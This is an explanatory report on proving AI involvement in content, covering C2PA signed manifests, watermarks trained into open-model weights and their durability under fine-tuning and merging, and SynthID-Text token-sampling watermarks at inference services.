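# Where to put proof of AI involvement: model weights, inference services, operating systems, secure hardware or cameras

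## What a proof of AI involvement must show, and where it can be attached

Content provenance is the origin and history of a digital file: what made it, with which tools, and what happened to it afterwards. Generative AI systems now produce text, images, audio and video that people often cannot tell from human work or from camera recordings. Engineers have developed several ways to mark such output, and several ways to mark genuine recordings. A provenance signal is anything attached to content, or kept about it, that tells a checker how the content came about. Five places in the chain, or layers, can supply one:

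- the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model
- the inference service, meaning the provider's servers that run the model and return its output
- the operating system of the user's own device
- a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that protects code and data from the rest of the machine, including its owner
- the capture device, such as a camera or a voice recorder.

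A user asks a web image generator for a picture of a flooded street. The weights turn the request into pixels and the inference service packs the pixels into a file, so either layer could mark the image, and the service can also keep a record of the request. The user saves the picture on a phone and erases a shop sign with an editing app. The operating system and the app handle this edit and may sign the result with a key held in the phone's TEE. The user then posts the picture on a social media platform, which is not one of the five layers. The platform makes a smaller copy and may drop the attached metadata. Someone else takes a screenshot, and their phone's operating system writes a new file that looks like the old one but has none of its attached records. No camera was involved in any of these steps. If the last person had instead photographed the screen with a signing camera, the camera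 would have accurately recorded that a photograph was taken, even though the flood in it never happened.

### Three claims

Someone who comes across the screenshot might want to establish any of three claims, and people often confuse them.

The claim "this AI system took part" is about one system, so a mark or record from that system can support it. The claim is true however small the system's contribution was. "A camera recorded this" is about a sensor at one moment. "No AI took part" is about the file's whole history, so a checker needs an unbroken record from the sensor to the present copy and a reason to trust every tool that wrote to that record.

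A photograph from which AI has erased one shop sign satisfies both positive claims at once. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of images, audio and video, describes an attack that exploits this overlap. The attacker uses a generative tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph, and the tool accurately marks the result as partly AI-made. A checker that reads only the watermark then correctly reports an AI-generated or AI-modified picture, and the attacker can dismiss the real event as a fake. The study proposes showing viewers a thumbnail of the original and the region of the edit, so that they can judge whether the edit matters.

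A camera record also doesn't show that a photo was made without AI. Young and colleagues point out that photo applications may apply AI touch-ups without the user realising it. They expect most media to become a mixture of real and synthetic material. If that happens, little media will be free of AI, and viewers will learn little from a yes-or-no label.

A missing signal supports none of the three claims. The file may come from a generator that adds no marks, from a camera that signs nothing, or from a marked original that later lost its marks. Young and colleagues note that malicious content from open-source models will not carry the marks, and for now most files will fail their checks because nobody certified them.

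The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the standards body behind the signed file records known as Content Credentials, gives somewhat inconsistent advice about media without credentials. Its explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust such media, and warns against judging a file on that basis alone. Its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) tells organisations to treat content with missing or invalid credentials cautiously. The explainer is the safer guide, because most files have no credentials, including footage of human rights abuses filmed by bystanders who had no provenance tools. An invalid credential, by contrast, is some evidence that a file or its record has changed since signing, or that the signature itself is bad.

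### Kinds of signal

Signed metadata is a description of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file and protected by a digital signature. Ordinary metadata, such as the Exif fields where cameras store date and location, has no such protection, so anyone can rewrite it. Content Credentials are the main open standard for signed metadata, and the record they attach to a file is called a manifest. C2PA extended the standard to plain text documents and live video in version 2.3. Signed metadata can hold a detailed history, but it is easy to remove because it is stored alongside the content rather than in it.

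A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, in the choice of words, the pixels or the sound. An encoder inserts the pattern, and a matching decoder looks for it later. The pattern holds little data, often just an identification number that points to a fuller record elsewhere. Robust watermarks withstand a good deal of compression and editing, while fragile ones are designed to break under mild changes. Detection is probabilistic, so a decoder will sometimes miss a mark or find one that is not there. Visible marks, such as a logo in the corner, are useful for honest disclosure, but even a novice can remove or copy them.

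Fingerprinting leaves the content unchanged. Software computes a short code from the picture or sound and looks it up in a database of earlier codes. These codes are soft hashes, which stay the same or nearly the same when somebody resizes or recompresses the file. Because of that tolerance, two different pictures can produce the same code, so C2PA (2025) recommends that a person review any record a fingerprint search finds. The search can find only files whose codes are already in the database.

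A provider log is the inference service's own record of its requests and outputs. Users cannot edit it, and it does not depend on anything in the file. But only the provider can consult it directly, and the provider needs a fingerprint, a watermark number or the output itself to match a copy found elsewhere with a log entry.

AI detectors estimate from a file's appearance whether a machine made it. They fall outside this list because they do not rely on anything the maker attached or kept. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors could reach about 95% accuracy on files that come from known generators and that nobody has altered to fool the detector. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf image detectors fell below 70% precision on hard test sets.

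### Hash, signature and certificate

Signed metadata relies on three pieces of cryptography.

A hash function H turns a file f of any length into a number H(f) of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the commonly used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same number, changing one bit gives an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same number. This is a hard hash, unlike the soft hashes used in fingerprinting, which tolerate small changes to a file. A checker with a trustworthy copy of H(f) can confirm that a file is exactly f.

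A digital signature makes the copy trustworthy. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature is valid for that message. No one can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key, and a signature for one message is not valid for another.

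This still leaves open whose key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The checker keeps a list of trusted authorities and follows the chain of signatures from the holder's certificate up to one of them. C2PA points out that web browsers and PDF signatures use the same type of certificate as it does. But C2PA keeps its own trust list, for authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software that makes Content Credentials.

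### How a manifest comes about, and how a checker validates it

In its technical specification, C2PA divides a manifest into assertions, a claim and a claim signature. For the picture of the flooded street, the inference service would go through these steps:

1. It writes the assertions, which are statements about the file. One of them lists actions. Here the action is "created", with a source type that identifies the creator as an AI system. Other assertions can hold a thumbnail, a location or details of the equipment.
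2. It computes a hash of the file, leaving out the stretch where the manifest itself will go, and stores the result as a further assertion. C2PA calls this the hard binding, because it ties the manifest to one exact file.
3. It draws up the claim, a list of all the assertions with a hash of each. Changing an assertion later would break the match with the claim.
4. It signs the claim with its private key and encloses its certificate. It may also obtain a time-stamp from an independent authority. Without one, the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires.
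5. It embeds the manifest in the file, or stores it elsewhere if the format has no room for it.

If the phone app that erases the shop sign supports the standard, it adds its own manifest and lists the earlier file as an ingredient. It also validates the old manifest then and records the result. Anyone who checks the file later has to rely on that record, because the original pixels are usually gone and nobody can recompute their hash.

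To validate a file, the checker's software finds the most recent manifest, compares each assertion with its hash in the claim, and tests the signature with the public key in the certificate. It also checks that the certificate was in force at the time of signing and that the authority has not revoked it. If all these checks succeed, the manifest's status is "Valid", or "Trusted" if the certificate also leads back to an authority on the checker's trust list. Finally, the software hashes the file again and compares the result with the hard binding.

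A grade of "valid" on its own means that the record is intact, but the signer may be someone no listed authority has vetted. A trusted manifest with a matching hash also proves that the covered parts of the file have not changed since signing and that the signature came from the named signer's key. The signer is normally a product, such as a camera model or an image generator. C2PA's *FAQs* explain that the core standard does not attribute content to people or organisations, to protect privacy, though extensions can.

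None of this makes the assertions true. C2PA leaves consumers to decide whether to believe them, based on the signer's identity and any other evidence. "Created" assertions are the signer's own statements. "Gathered" assertions came from elsewhere, such as a person typing into a form, and C2PA does not attribute them to the signer. An Exif location can therefore be in the part of the file that the hash protects even though the signer has not vouched for it. The hash shows only that nobody has altered the location since the hash was made.

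The recorded history can also be incomplete. If someone crops a picture in a tool that doesn't support Content Credentials and then opens it in one that does, C2PA says the new signer implicitly attests to the crop, even though there is no record of it. The same could happen with an AI edit, so a trusted manifest with no record of AI does not prove that no AI was involved. Version 2.3 recommends that signers declare whether their list of actions is complete, but that declaration is also a statement by the signer.

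An attacker can fake Content Credentials without breaking the cryptography. Young and colleagues describe one who signs an AI image with a stolen certificate and asserts that a camera captured it. The image passes the checks until somebody reports the theft and the trust list changes. The C2PA answers are right that forging a signature without the key would require breaking current cryptographic standards, but they overstate the protection when they say this of faking Content Credentials in general.

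The same study examined 60 combinations of results that a checker could get from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, assuming that generation and signing took place in a well-protected data centre. Twenty gave high confidence. In each of these, either the manifest in the file validates, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. Both require an exact match, so the screenshot of the flooded street cannot give high confidence even if its watermark is readable, because its bytes differ from those of the signed file. The watermark may still identify the right generator, but with less certainty.

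### What each layer can observe

A layer can only give evidence of events that leave a trace there.

| Layer | Information available there | Information out of reach | Signals it can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The prompt, and the output as the model produces it | The user's identity, later edits | Watermark |
| Inference service | Account, prompt, output, time, model version | Edits after download, output of models elsewhere | Manifest, watermark, fingerprint, log |
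| Operating system | Which apps run, which files they open and save, screenshots | What happened to a file before it arrived, and what an app does internally unless the app reports it | Manifest, watermark |
| Trusted execution environment | The code running inside it and the data it receives | Whether the data were genuine on arrival | Signature, and a signed report of the running code (remote attestation) |
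| Capture device | Sensor data, time, settings, sometimes location | Whether the scene was staged or was itself a screen, and later edits | Manifest, watermark |

No row covers the whole history of the flooded street picture, so evidence that no AI took part would have to come from several layers, each passing its record to the next.

The table also assumes that each layer produces trustworthy manifests, which is a safer assumption for some layers than others. In a data centre, the administrators have reasons to keep the signing service secure. On a PC, the owner usually has administrator rights and can replace any program, including the one that writes manifests. Hardware can stop the owner from copying the signing key, but Young and colleagues found very limited protection against an unauthorised program using the key without copying it. They consider the problem more tractable on current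 phones, since Android and iOS shield apps from one another and from the owner, and can report whether the manifest software is running unmodified. Cameras range from simple models with little protection to professional ones with secure chips.

### Five tests

Five tests make it possible to compare the layers.

A signal survives stripping if it is still present after the file has been handled. Stripping can be deliberate, but it can also happen by accident, such as when someone exports a picture through a program that discards metadata.

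Resistance to forging is how hard it is to make content carry a signal that misstates its origin. A forger might pass off AI output as a camera recording, or a real recording as AI output. How much this test matters depends on the claim, because hiding the use of AI requires removing a signal, while faking a photograph's credentials requires forging one. A signal that is easy to remove can therefore still serve a photographer well if it is hard to forge.

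Coverage depends on who can avoid the layer altogether. Even a perfect mark from one inference service does not help identify pictures from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and change. Coverage also depends on how many manufacturers take part. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme, which opened in June 2025 and tests whether products implement the C2PA standard correctly and securely. Products outside the programme can also use the standard, but without that assessment.

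The error rate consists of two figures. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked content that a detector wrongly reports as marked. The detection rate is the share of marked content that it finds. Neither figure means much without the other, because a detector that reports a mark in every file has a detection rate of 100% but is useless. Chance errors have to be measured for watermarks and fingerprints, but for hard hashes and signatures they are so rare that a checker can ignore them.

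A signal can reduce privacy by disclosing information about the people who made, edited or checked the content. A manifest can contain a location, and C2PA allows the prompt behind an AI image to be recorded as an ingredient. When a file becomes an ingredient of a new one, an editor may delete most assertions from the original file's manifest, but C2PA requires a note of the deletion and forbids removing the list of actions or the hard binding. A provider's log can link a picture to an account without adding anything to the file. If a manifest is stored on an outside server, fetching it can reveal to the server's operator that someone is examining the file.

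## Marks trained into a model's weights

The web generator in the flooded-street example ran on its provider's servers, so the provider could mark every picture before the user received it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because users run the model on their own machines.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) explains why text watermarks for open-source models need to be in the weights. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and separate code then draws the next token. Most text watermarks work at the drawing step, so people who run the model themselves can leave the watermark out by using their own drawing code. A mark can reach their text only if it is already in the probabilities, which come from the weights. The developer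 therefore changes the weights once, before release, and keeps a secret key for detecting the mark later. Every unaltered copy of the model then produces marked text with ordinary software.

### Imitating a marked model

The most widely used way to train a mark into the weights is distillation, in which a student model is trained to imitate a teacher. Gu and colleagues introduced the method for watermarks in 2024. The teacher is the original model with a sampling watermark, usually KGW, switched on. KGW uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to pick a "green" part of the vocabulary, often a quarter of it, and raises the probability of those tokens.

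Let p₀ be the original model's probabilities at a given position in a text, f(p₀) those probabilities after the watermark has raised the green tokens', and p the student's probabilities. Training minimises KL(f(p₀) ‖ p), summed over all positions in the training texts. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The student learns to favour green tokens, so it needs no special sampling code. In a simpler variant, the student trains on texts that the watermarked teacher wrote.

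To check a text, the detector recomputes the green lists and counts the green tokens, which requires only the text and the key. However, a model trained on marked text reproduces the mark imperfectly. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a student model on text from a marked copy of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The chance that a random marked text scored higher than a random unmarked one was 0.99 for text from the marked copy and 0.84 for text from the student.

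### Adding secret noise

GaussMark avoids training altogether. Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, take one weight matrix θ in the model and add random noise to it:

θ′ = θ + σZ

Z is the secret key, and each of its entries is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The small number σ sets the strength of the mark. The method relies on the observation that small random changes to a language model's weights barely affect the quality of its text.

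The detector works with the original weights θ. For a text y, let log p(y) be the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the original model considers the text. The gradient g says, for each entry of θ, how much a small increase in that entry would raise log p(y). If σ is small, the marked model's log-likelihood for y exceeds the original model's by about σ⟨Z, g⟩, where ⟨Z, g⟩ means multiplying matching entries of Z and g and adding up the results. Text from the marked model tends to be text that the marked model considers more likely than the original does, so ⟨Z, g⟩ tends to be positive. The detector divides by the length of g to get a score:

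ψ = ⟨Z, g⟩ / ‖g‖

If a text's author had no access to the key or the marked model, Z is unrelated to g and ψ follows a standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. The detector needs the text, the key and the unmarked weights, and it computes g with one forward and one backward pass through the model. The published formula also includes the prompt, which a checker rarely has.

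More noise makes the mark easier to detect but also makes the text worse. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) shows that the average KL divergence from the original model is at most Cσ²d, where d is the number of weights that receive noise and C is a constant. Increasing σ or d makes the mark easier to detect but raises this limit.

MarkTune starts by adding a small amount of noise to the model's weights and then trains the model further, using the GaussMark score ψ of the texts it writes as a reward. To protect quality, Zhao and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the model close to human-written text or to a stronger model of the same family. They don't penalize distance from the original model, as is usual, because a stronger mark requires moving away from it. On news text, at a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate rose from 78.8% with GaussMark to 96.4% with MarkTune for Qwen3-4B,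 and from 71.2% to 98.2% for Llama 2 7B, with about the same text quality. The detector needs the key and the unmarked weights, but it did not use the prompt in the experiments.

### Changing one part of the model, or the rule itself

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) puts the mark only in the last step of the model. At each position, the model multiplies its internal state h, a list of numbers, by an output matrix U to get a score for every token. *OpenStamp* replaces U with U + GSP. First, P maps h to a space in which sentences with similar meanings lie close together. Then S selects, approximately, one of a fixed set of green lists based on that position, and G raises the scores of the tokens on that list. Paraphrases of a sentence should lead to similar lists, which helps the mark survive rewording.

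The OpenStamp detector compares how likely the text is under the marked and the unmarked model by averaging log(p_marked / p_original) over the tokens. It needs both models but not the prompt. It detected more than 99% of marked text at a false positive rate of 1%. But the score has no fixed distribution for unmarked text, so its typical value depends on who or what wrote the text.

Xue and colleagues designed OpenMark to address the gap between teacher and student. Ordinary distillation uses a fixed rule for choosing green tokens, even if it is hard for the student to learn. OpenMark trains the rule together with the student. A small scoring model reads the preceding ten words and gives every possible next token a positive or negative score, and the student learns to favour tokens with high scores. Training could otherwise make all the scores zero, which would be easy to imitate but leave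 no mark, so it also penalises scores close to zero. The detector averages the scores of the tokens in the text. It needs the private scoring model, but not the language model or the prompt. The detection rate was 92% at a false positive rate of 1%.

WoE (Watermarking of Experts) is for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) use a secret seed to choose a green list of tokens and three experts in the later layers. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the three are hidden among 1,020 candidates. Training makes these experts favour green tokens and keeps the model's behaviour unchanged for tokens that do not pass through them.

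To check a text, the WoE detector runs it through the marked model and notes which positions used a marked expert. It counts the green tokens that follow those positions (H) and uses the unmarked model to estimate the probability μ of a green token at each one. The score is

(H − Σμ) / √Σμ(1 − μ)

which is the surplus of green tokens divided by its expected spread. The detector therefore needs the seed and both versions of the model. Over eight models, WoE detected 92.5% of texts of 300 tokens on average at a false positive rate of 1%. At 100 tokens it found only about half.

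### Image decoders

Many image generators first produce a compressed version of a picture, which a decoder network then turns into pixels. Stable Signature, which Pierre Fernandez and colleagues published in 2023, puts the mark in the decoder. The developer first trains an extractor network to read a hidden string of bits from a picture, then retrains the decoder until every picture it produces yields the same chosen string, while keeping the pictures close to those of the original decoder. A checker runs the extractor and counts the bits that match the chosen string. The checker needs the extractor and the string, but not the generator or the prompt.

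Other image models build pictures from a fixed set of visual tokens, much as a language model builds text. Xue and colleagues tested a token watermark on one such model and detected 90% of the marked images at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Method | Where the mark sits | What the detector needs besides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Throughout the trained weights | Key |
| GaussMark | One weight matrix | Key, unmarked weights and, in the published formula, the prompt |
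| MarkTune | Weights trained further after a GaussMark change | Key and unmarked weights |
| OpenStamp | Output layer | Marked and unmarked models |
| OpenMark | Throughout the trained weights | Private scoring model |
| WoE | Three experts | Secret seed, marked and unmarked models |
| Stable Signature | Image decoder | Extractor and bit string |

### Durability under further training

People who download open models often train them further on their own material, usually to improve them at some task and without considering the watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues call a mark's ability to survive such changes to the weights "durability". In the first systematic test of durability, they marked Llama 2 7B by several methods, trained it further, had it write 100 texts of 200 tokens and ran the detectors on them. Later studies used a similar design. Some updated all the weights, and others used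 LoRA, which trains small added matrices and takes less computation.

| Study | Further training | False positive rate | Method | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 2,500 steps on web text, all weights | 5% | Distilled KGW | 99% | 22% |
| | | | GaussMark | 99% | 29% |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 1,000 LoRA steps on web text | 1% | WoE | 95.3% and 91.6% | 60.4% and 65.5% |
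| | | | GaussMark, adapted | 88.1% and 86.3% | 38.5% and 37.2% |
| | | | Distilled KGW | 90.1% and 85.8% | 17.2% and 18.6% |
| Xue and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 1,500 steps on mathematics | 5% | OpenMark | 99% | 37% |
| | | | Distilled KGW | 96% | 23% |

The newer methods do better than the older ones in each comparison, but the newer methods' designers ran the comparisons. WoE kept about two thirds of its original detection rate, the GaussMark variant somewhat under half, and distilled KGW about a fifth. Most of WoE's loss came in the first 500 steps. OpenMark detected 70% of texts after 300 steps, but later only 37%. At the stricter false positive rate of 1%, it detected 43% and then 17%.

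Results from different studies are hard to compare because the models, training data and false positive rates differ. In the test by Gloaguen and colleagues, LoRA damaged the watermark much less than training all the weights did. After 2,500 steps on web text, distilled KGW was still detectable in 52% of texts with LoRA and 22% with full training. Each test used only 100 texts, so chance alone can shift a rate near 50% by five points or more.

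Zhao and colleagues found that MarkTune's mark faded no faster than GaussMark's under LoRA training. Because MarkTune's mark started with a higher detection rate, that rate was still substantial after 1,500 steps.

Detection falls most in the subject of the new training. Bakshi and colleagues trained marked copies of Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers that teaches a model to follow requests. At a false positive rate of 1%, OpenStamp then detected 100% of news texts but only 69.9% of answers to instructions. Distilled KGW detected 95.2% of the news texts but only 9.0% of the answers. A method by Christ and colleagues matched OpenStamp on the answers, with 70.7%, but it needs an output component that most open models lack. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern after a marked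 model was specialised in a subject or language. Detection fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25% within the speciality, and to between 28% and 40% elsewhere. A test on news text alone can therefore greatly overstate a mark's durability in the work the model was newly trained to do.

Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that a model fits on smaller machines, does little harm to the marks. OpenStamp detected at least 99.8% of texts before and after quantisation to 8 or 4 bits. WoE lost at most 2.7 points at 8 bits and about 5 or 6 points at 4 bits.

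Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models into one, often by averaging them, does more damage. When Xue and colleagues merged a marked model in equal parts with its unmarked original, OpenMark's detection rate fell to 57% at a false positive rate of 5%, and no older method exceeded 34%. This is a hard test because people normally merge models that all descend from the marked release.

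Scharff and colleagues use training to prepare the mark for merging. At each step they form a temporary model αθ + (1 − α)θ₀ from the current weights θ and the unmarked weights θ₀, with a randomly chosen α, and adjust θ so that the mixture is marked. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average, and by up to 51. When they merged two specialised descendants of the marked model, detection was higher in the merged model than in either descendant, so merging restored some of the detectability lost in specialised training.

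Longer training on marked text also helps the mark survive further training. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a watermark into GPT-2, a small older model, using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 further steps on mathematics, the detector found 91% of texts instead of 66%, at a false positive rate of 5%. After the same number of steps on web text, it found 84% instead of 73%. Doing this for a modern model would be expensive, and nobody knows whether the gain would carry over.

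Further training causes detectors to miss marks, but it doesn't necessarily cause false alarms. When te Lintelo and colleagues also trained the unmarked models further, their detector flagged between 0.8% and 1.2% of the resulting texts, close to the intended false alarm rate of 1%.

### The open-weight gap

Gloaguen and colleagues warn that malicious users can avoid every service that marks its output by running a capable open model. Marks trained into the weights can only partly solve this problem.

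Marking a model that people have already downloaded would do little, because nobody can recall the unmarked copies. OpenStamp, OpenMark and WoE all assume that the developer keeps the unmarked version private, and Bakshi and colleagues state that their method does not apply to models whose original weights are already public. They have released marked copies of four popular open models, which are useful for research and demonstrations, but anyone can still use the unmarked originals.

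Developers of new models can decline to add a mark, and they have some reasons to. WoE raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, by 14% on average. It lowered scores on a programming test by 1.8 points, although the average loss over five tests was 0.4 points. The developer must also guard the unmarked weights and run a detector for others to use. Much of the benefit goes to people who want to check texts rather than to the developer.

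It is unclear whether any major open-weight model released in 2025 or 2026 produces marked output. In the durability tests, researchers added the marks themselves and did not test any that a developer had shipped. A developer could also mark a model without announcing it. Outsiders might still detect the mark, since Gloaguen and colleagues point out that distilled marks are susceptible to the same tests that can reveal a sampling watermark without the key.

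Derived models, the third part of the gap, are numerous. In early 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues counted almost 200,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads, and described sharing edited versions as a main use of open models. By July 2026, the site hosted over 40,000 merged models, according to Scharff and colleagues.

Supporters of marking can argue that a watermark would still cover much ordinary text even if determined users can avoid it, because most people have no interest in defeating it and never alter a model. This argument holds best for popular releases that people use as published. Newer methods detect around nine in ten texts or more from unaltered models, and quantised copies, which suit home computers, keep nearly all of the mark. But many people who never alter a model download one that somebody else has specialised or merged. Their text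 may carry only a faint mark, and they would have no way of knowing. The argument also does not apply to models that never had a mark.

### What a detected mark proves

A mark in an open model's text identifies the model, not a person or company, because every copy has the same mark and the developer has no record of who ran it. Gloaguen and colleagues add that users can fairly easily get an open model to write harmful text that carries a genuine mark. The mark doesn't show whether the developer approved of such text or had any part in it.

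The mark can also spread to other models. Te Lintelo and colleagues trained an ordinary Llama 3 8B model on text from WoE-marked models, and the detector then flagged about 80% of its output. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar transfer for a watermark that a service adds while generating text. A detected mark is therefore good evidence that the marked model or a descendant of it took part, but weaker evidence that the marked model itself wrote the text. This is useful to a developer who suspects theft or copying, and te Lintelo and colleagues designed WoE for cases of stolen weights.

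Other marks in weights serve only to prove who owns a model and cannot show where a text came from. A language model represents each token internally as a list of numbers, and *SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) creates a second, secret list for every token. Training teaches the model to understand questions in either form. An owner who suspects that another company has copied the model gives that company's model questions in the secret form and checks whether it answers sensibly, which an unrelated model should not be able to do.

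This test requires access to the part of the suspect model that accepts the internal lists of numbers, which an ordinary chat window does not provide. The model's normal answers contain no detectable mark, so a reader who has only a suspicious text cannot use SAME.

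## Marks and signatures added by the inference service

A company that runs its own model can mark text without training the mark into the weights. Its servers also run the code that picks each token from the model's probabilities, and the company can change how that code picks tokens. Users cannot replace the code, and retraining the model doesn't weaken the mark. The servers can also watermark and sign the picture and sound files they produce, and keep a record of everything they send out.

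### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind developed SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot and Anthropic has adapted for Claude. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) divides the method into a generator of random seeds, a rule for choosing tokens and a scoring function for the detector.

For each new token, the service hashes a secret key together with the four preceding tokens to produce a seed. From the seed, it computes several scores for every candidate token, each either 0 or 1. These scores look random to anyone without the key. They also change with the preceding tokens, so a given score for "grey" may be 1 in one sentence and 0 in the next.

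A knockout tournament then picks the token. With three rounds, it works like this:

1. The service draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities. A likely token may come up several times.
2. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher first score advances, and a coin flip settles ties.
3. The four winners form new pairs, and the second score decides.
4. The third score decides the final, and the winner becomes the next token of the text.

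Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Played out in full, that would take more than a billion candidates for every token, but software can calculate the odds instead. Let p(x) be the probability of token x before a round, g(x) its score in that round, and G the total probability of all tokens that score 1. The probability of x after the round is then

p′(x) = p(x) · (1 + g(x) − G)

The service can apply this formula once per round and draw a single token at the end. For Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, 30 rounds raised the time per token by 0.57%.

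Many services speed up generation with a small draft model, which proposes several tokens for the large model to accept or reject. This complicates marking the text, because both models affect which tokens are chosen. Dathathri and colleagues offer two solutions. One keeps the mark fully detectable but may slow the service, and the other keeps the speed but may make the mark harder to detect.

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It recomputes the seed at each position, looks up the scores of the token there, and averages them across all tokens and all rounds. The average is about one half for ordinary text and higher for marked text.

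### An example with one round

Suppose the tournament has one round and two candidates, and each word is one token. If the candidates are different words, their scores are equally likely to be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1. The winner scores 0 only in the first case, so 75% of the chosen words score 1.

In a text of 200 words, the detector would therefore count about 150 ones. A text written without the key would have about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. The marked text's count is seven standard deviations above that average, which practically never happens by accident. A detector that flagged every text with at least 117 ones would wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts.

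Now suppose the text is so predictable that both draws produce the same word 90% of the time, which happens when the model gives one word a probability of about 95%. When the two candidates are identical, the tournament has no effect, and the winner scores 1 only half the time. The overall probability of a 1 is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.525, so the expected count is 105, less than one standard deviation above chance. With the threshold at 117, the detector would identify only about 5% of such texts, and it would need around 2,200 words to identify half of them.

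Each round gives the detector another score for each word but uses up some of the model's remaining uncertainty, so later rounds help detection less. If the model is certain of the next word, even 30 rounds don't help.

Marks are weak in code and short factual answers because the model has few choices of wording. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "2 + 2 =", where only one continuation is right, so the watermark has no choice to influence. In code, the mark mostly has to rely on arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments. The problem extends beyond SynthID-Text. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues compared eight watermarking methods on seven tasks and found that they performed inconsistently across texts of different predictability.

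### Changing the probabilities or only the randomness

The green-list method KGW raises the probability of words on a secret list, which slightly changes the text the model produces. Researchers call such schemes distortion-based.

Other schemes keep the model's probabilities and replace only the random numbers used to choose each token. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed an early one in 2022, now known as Gumbel-max. For each possible token, the service takes the logarithm of its probability and adds a random number computed from the key and the preceding tokens. It then picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, the chance of picking each token is exactly the probability the model gave it. Anthropic compares this kind of watermark to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling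 a die. The game is just as random for the players, but someone who knows pi can recognise its digits in the moves afterwards.

SynthID-Text can work either way. With two candidates in each match, it belongs to the second group. Averaged over all possible keys, g(x) and G are both one half, so they cancel in the formula for p′(x), and the average of p′(x) is p(x). With more than two candidates per match, the mark is stronger, but p′(x) no longer averages to p(x). Dathathri and colleagues call the two-candidate setting non-distortionary and the other distortionary. Google uses the non-distortionary setting.

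However, a guarantee that holds on average over all keys is weaker in practice, because a service may use the same key for a long time. If the same four tokens come up twice in one response, they produce the same seed and favour the same words again, which can trap the text in a loop. SynthID-Text avoids this by leaving a token unmarked if the four tokens before it have already served as a seed in that response. People who ask the same question several times still get answers that are more alike than they would be without the mark.

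### Effects on quality

When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, users objected that it would make Claude's output worse, especially its code. Daring Fireball objected more broadly in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), a study from Case Western Reserve University, mentions press reports of cancelled subscriptions.

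Chance already influences a model's choice of words, so letting a secret key influence it need not make the writing worse. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, argues that nearly every output is one sample from a vast number of possible outputs of about equal quality, which leaves plenty of room for a mark. The objection that a watermark harms the writing is stronger against green lists, which can push the model towards words it would otherwise be less likely to choose.

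Google tested the effect on real users by sending a random share of Gemini requests to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, well within the range expected by chance. Thumbs ratings are a crude measure and Google ran the test itself, but a sample that large would probably have revealed an obvious loss of quality. In a smaller controlled test, people compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

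Nemecek and colleagues independently tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. For each of 500 questions, they generated a marked answer, an unmarked answer from the same random starting point, and a second unmarked answer from a different one. The third answer was a control to show how much two unmarked answers differ. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

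| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity of prose | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Programs that passed their tests, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Programs that passed their tests, marked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Chance that marked prose outscores unmarked prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Chance that marked code outscores unmarked code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

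The detection rates in the table are for a false positive rate of 1%.

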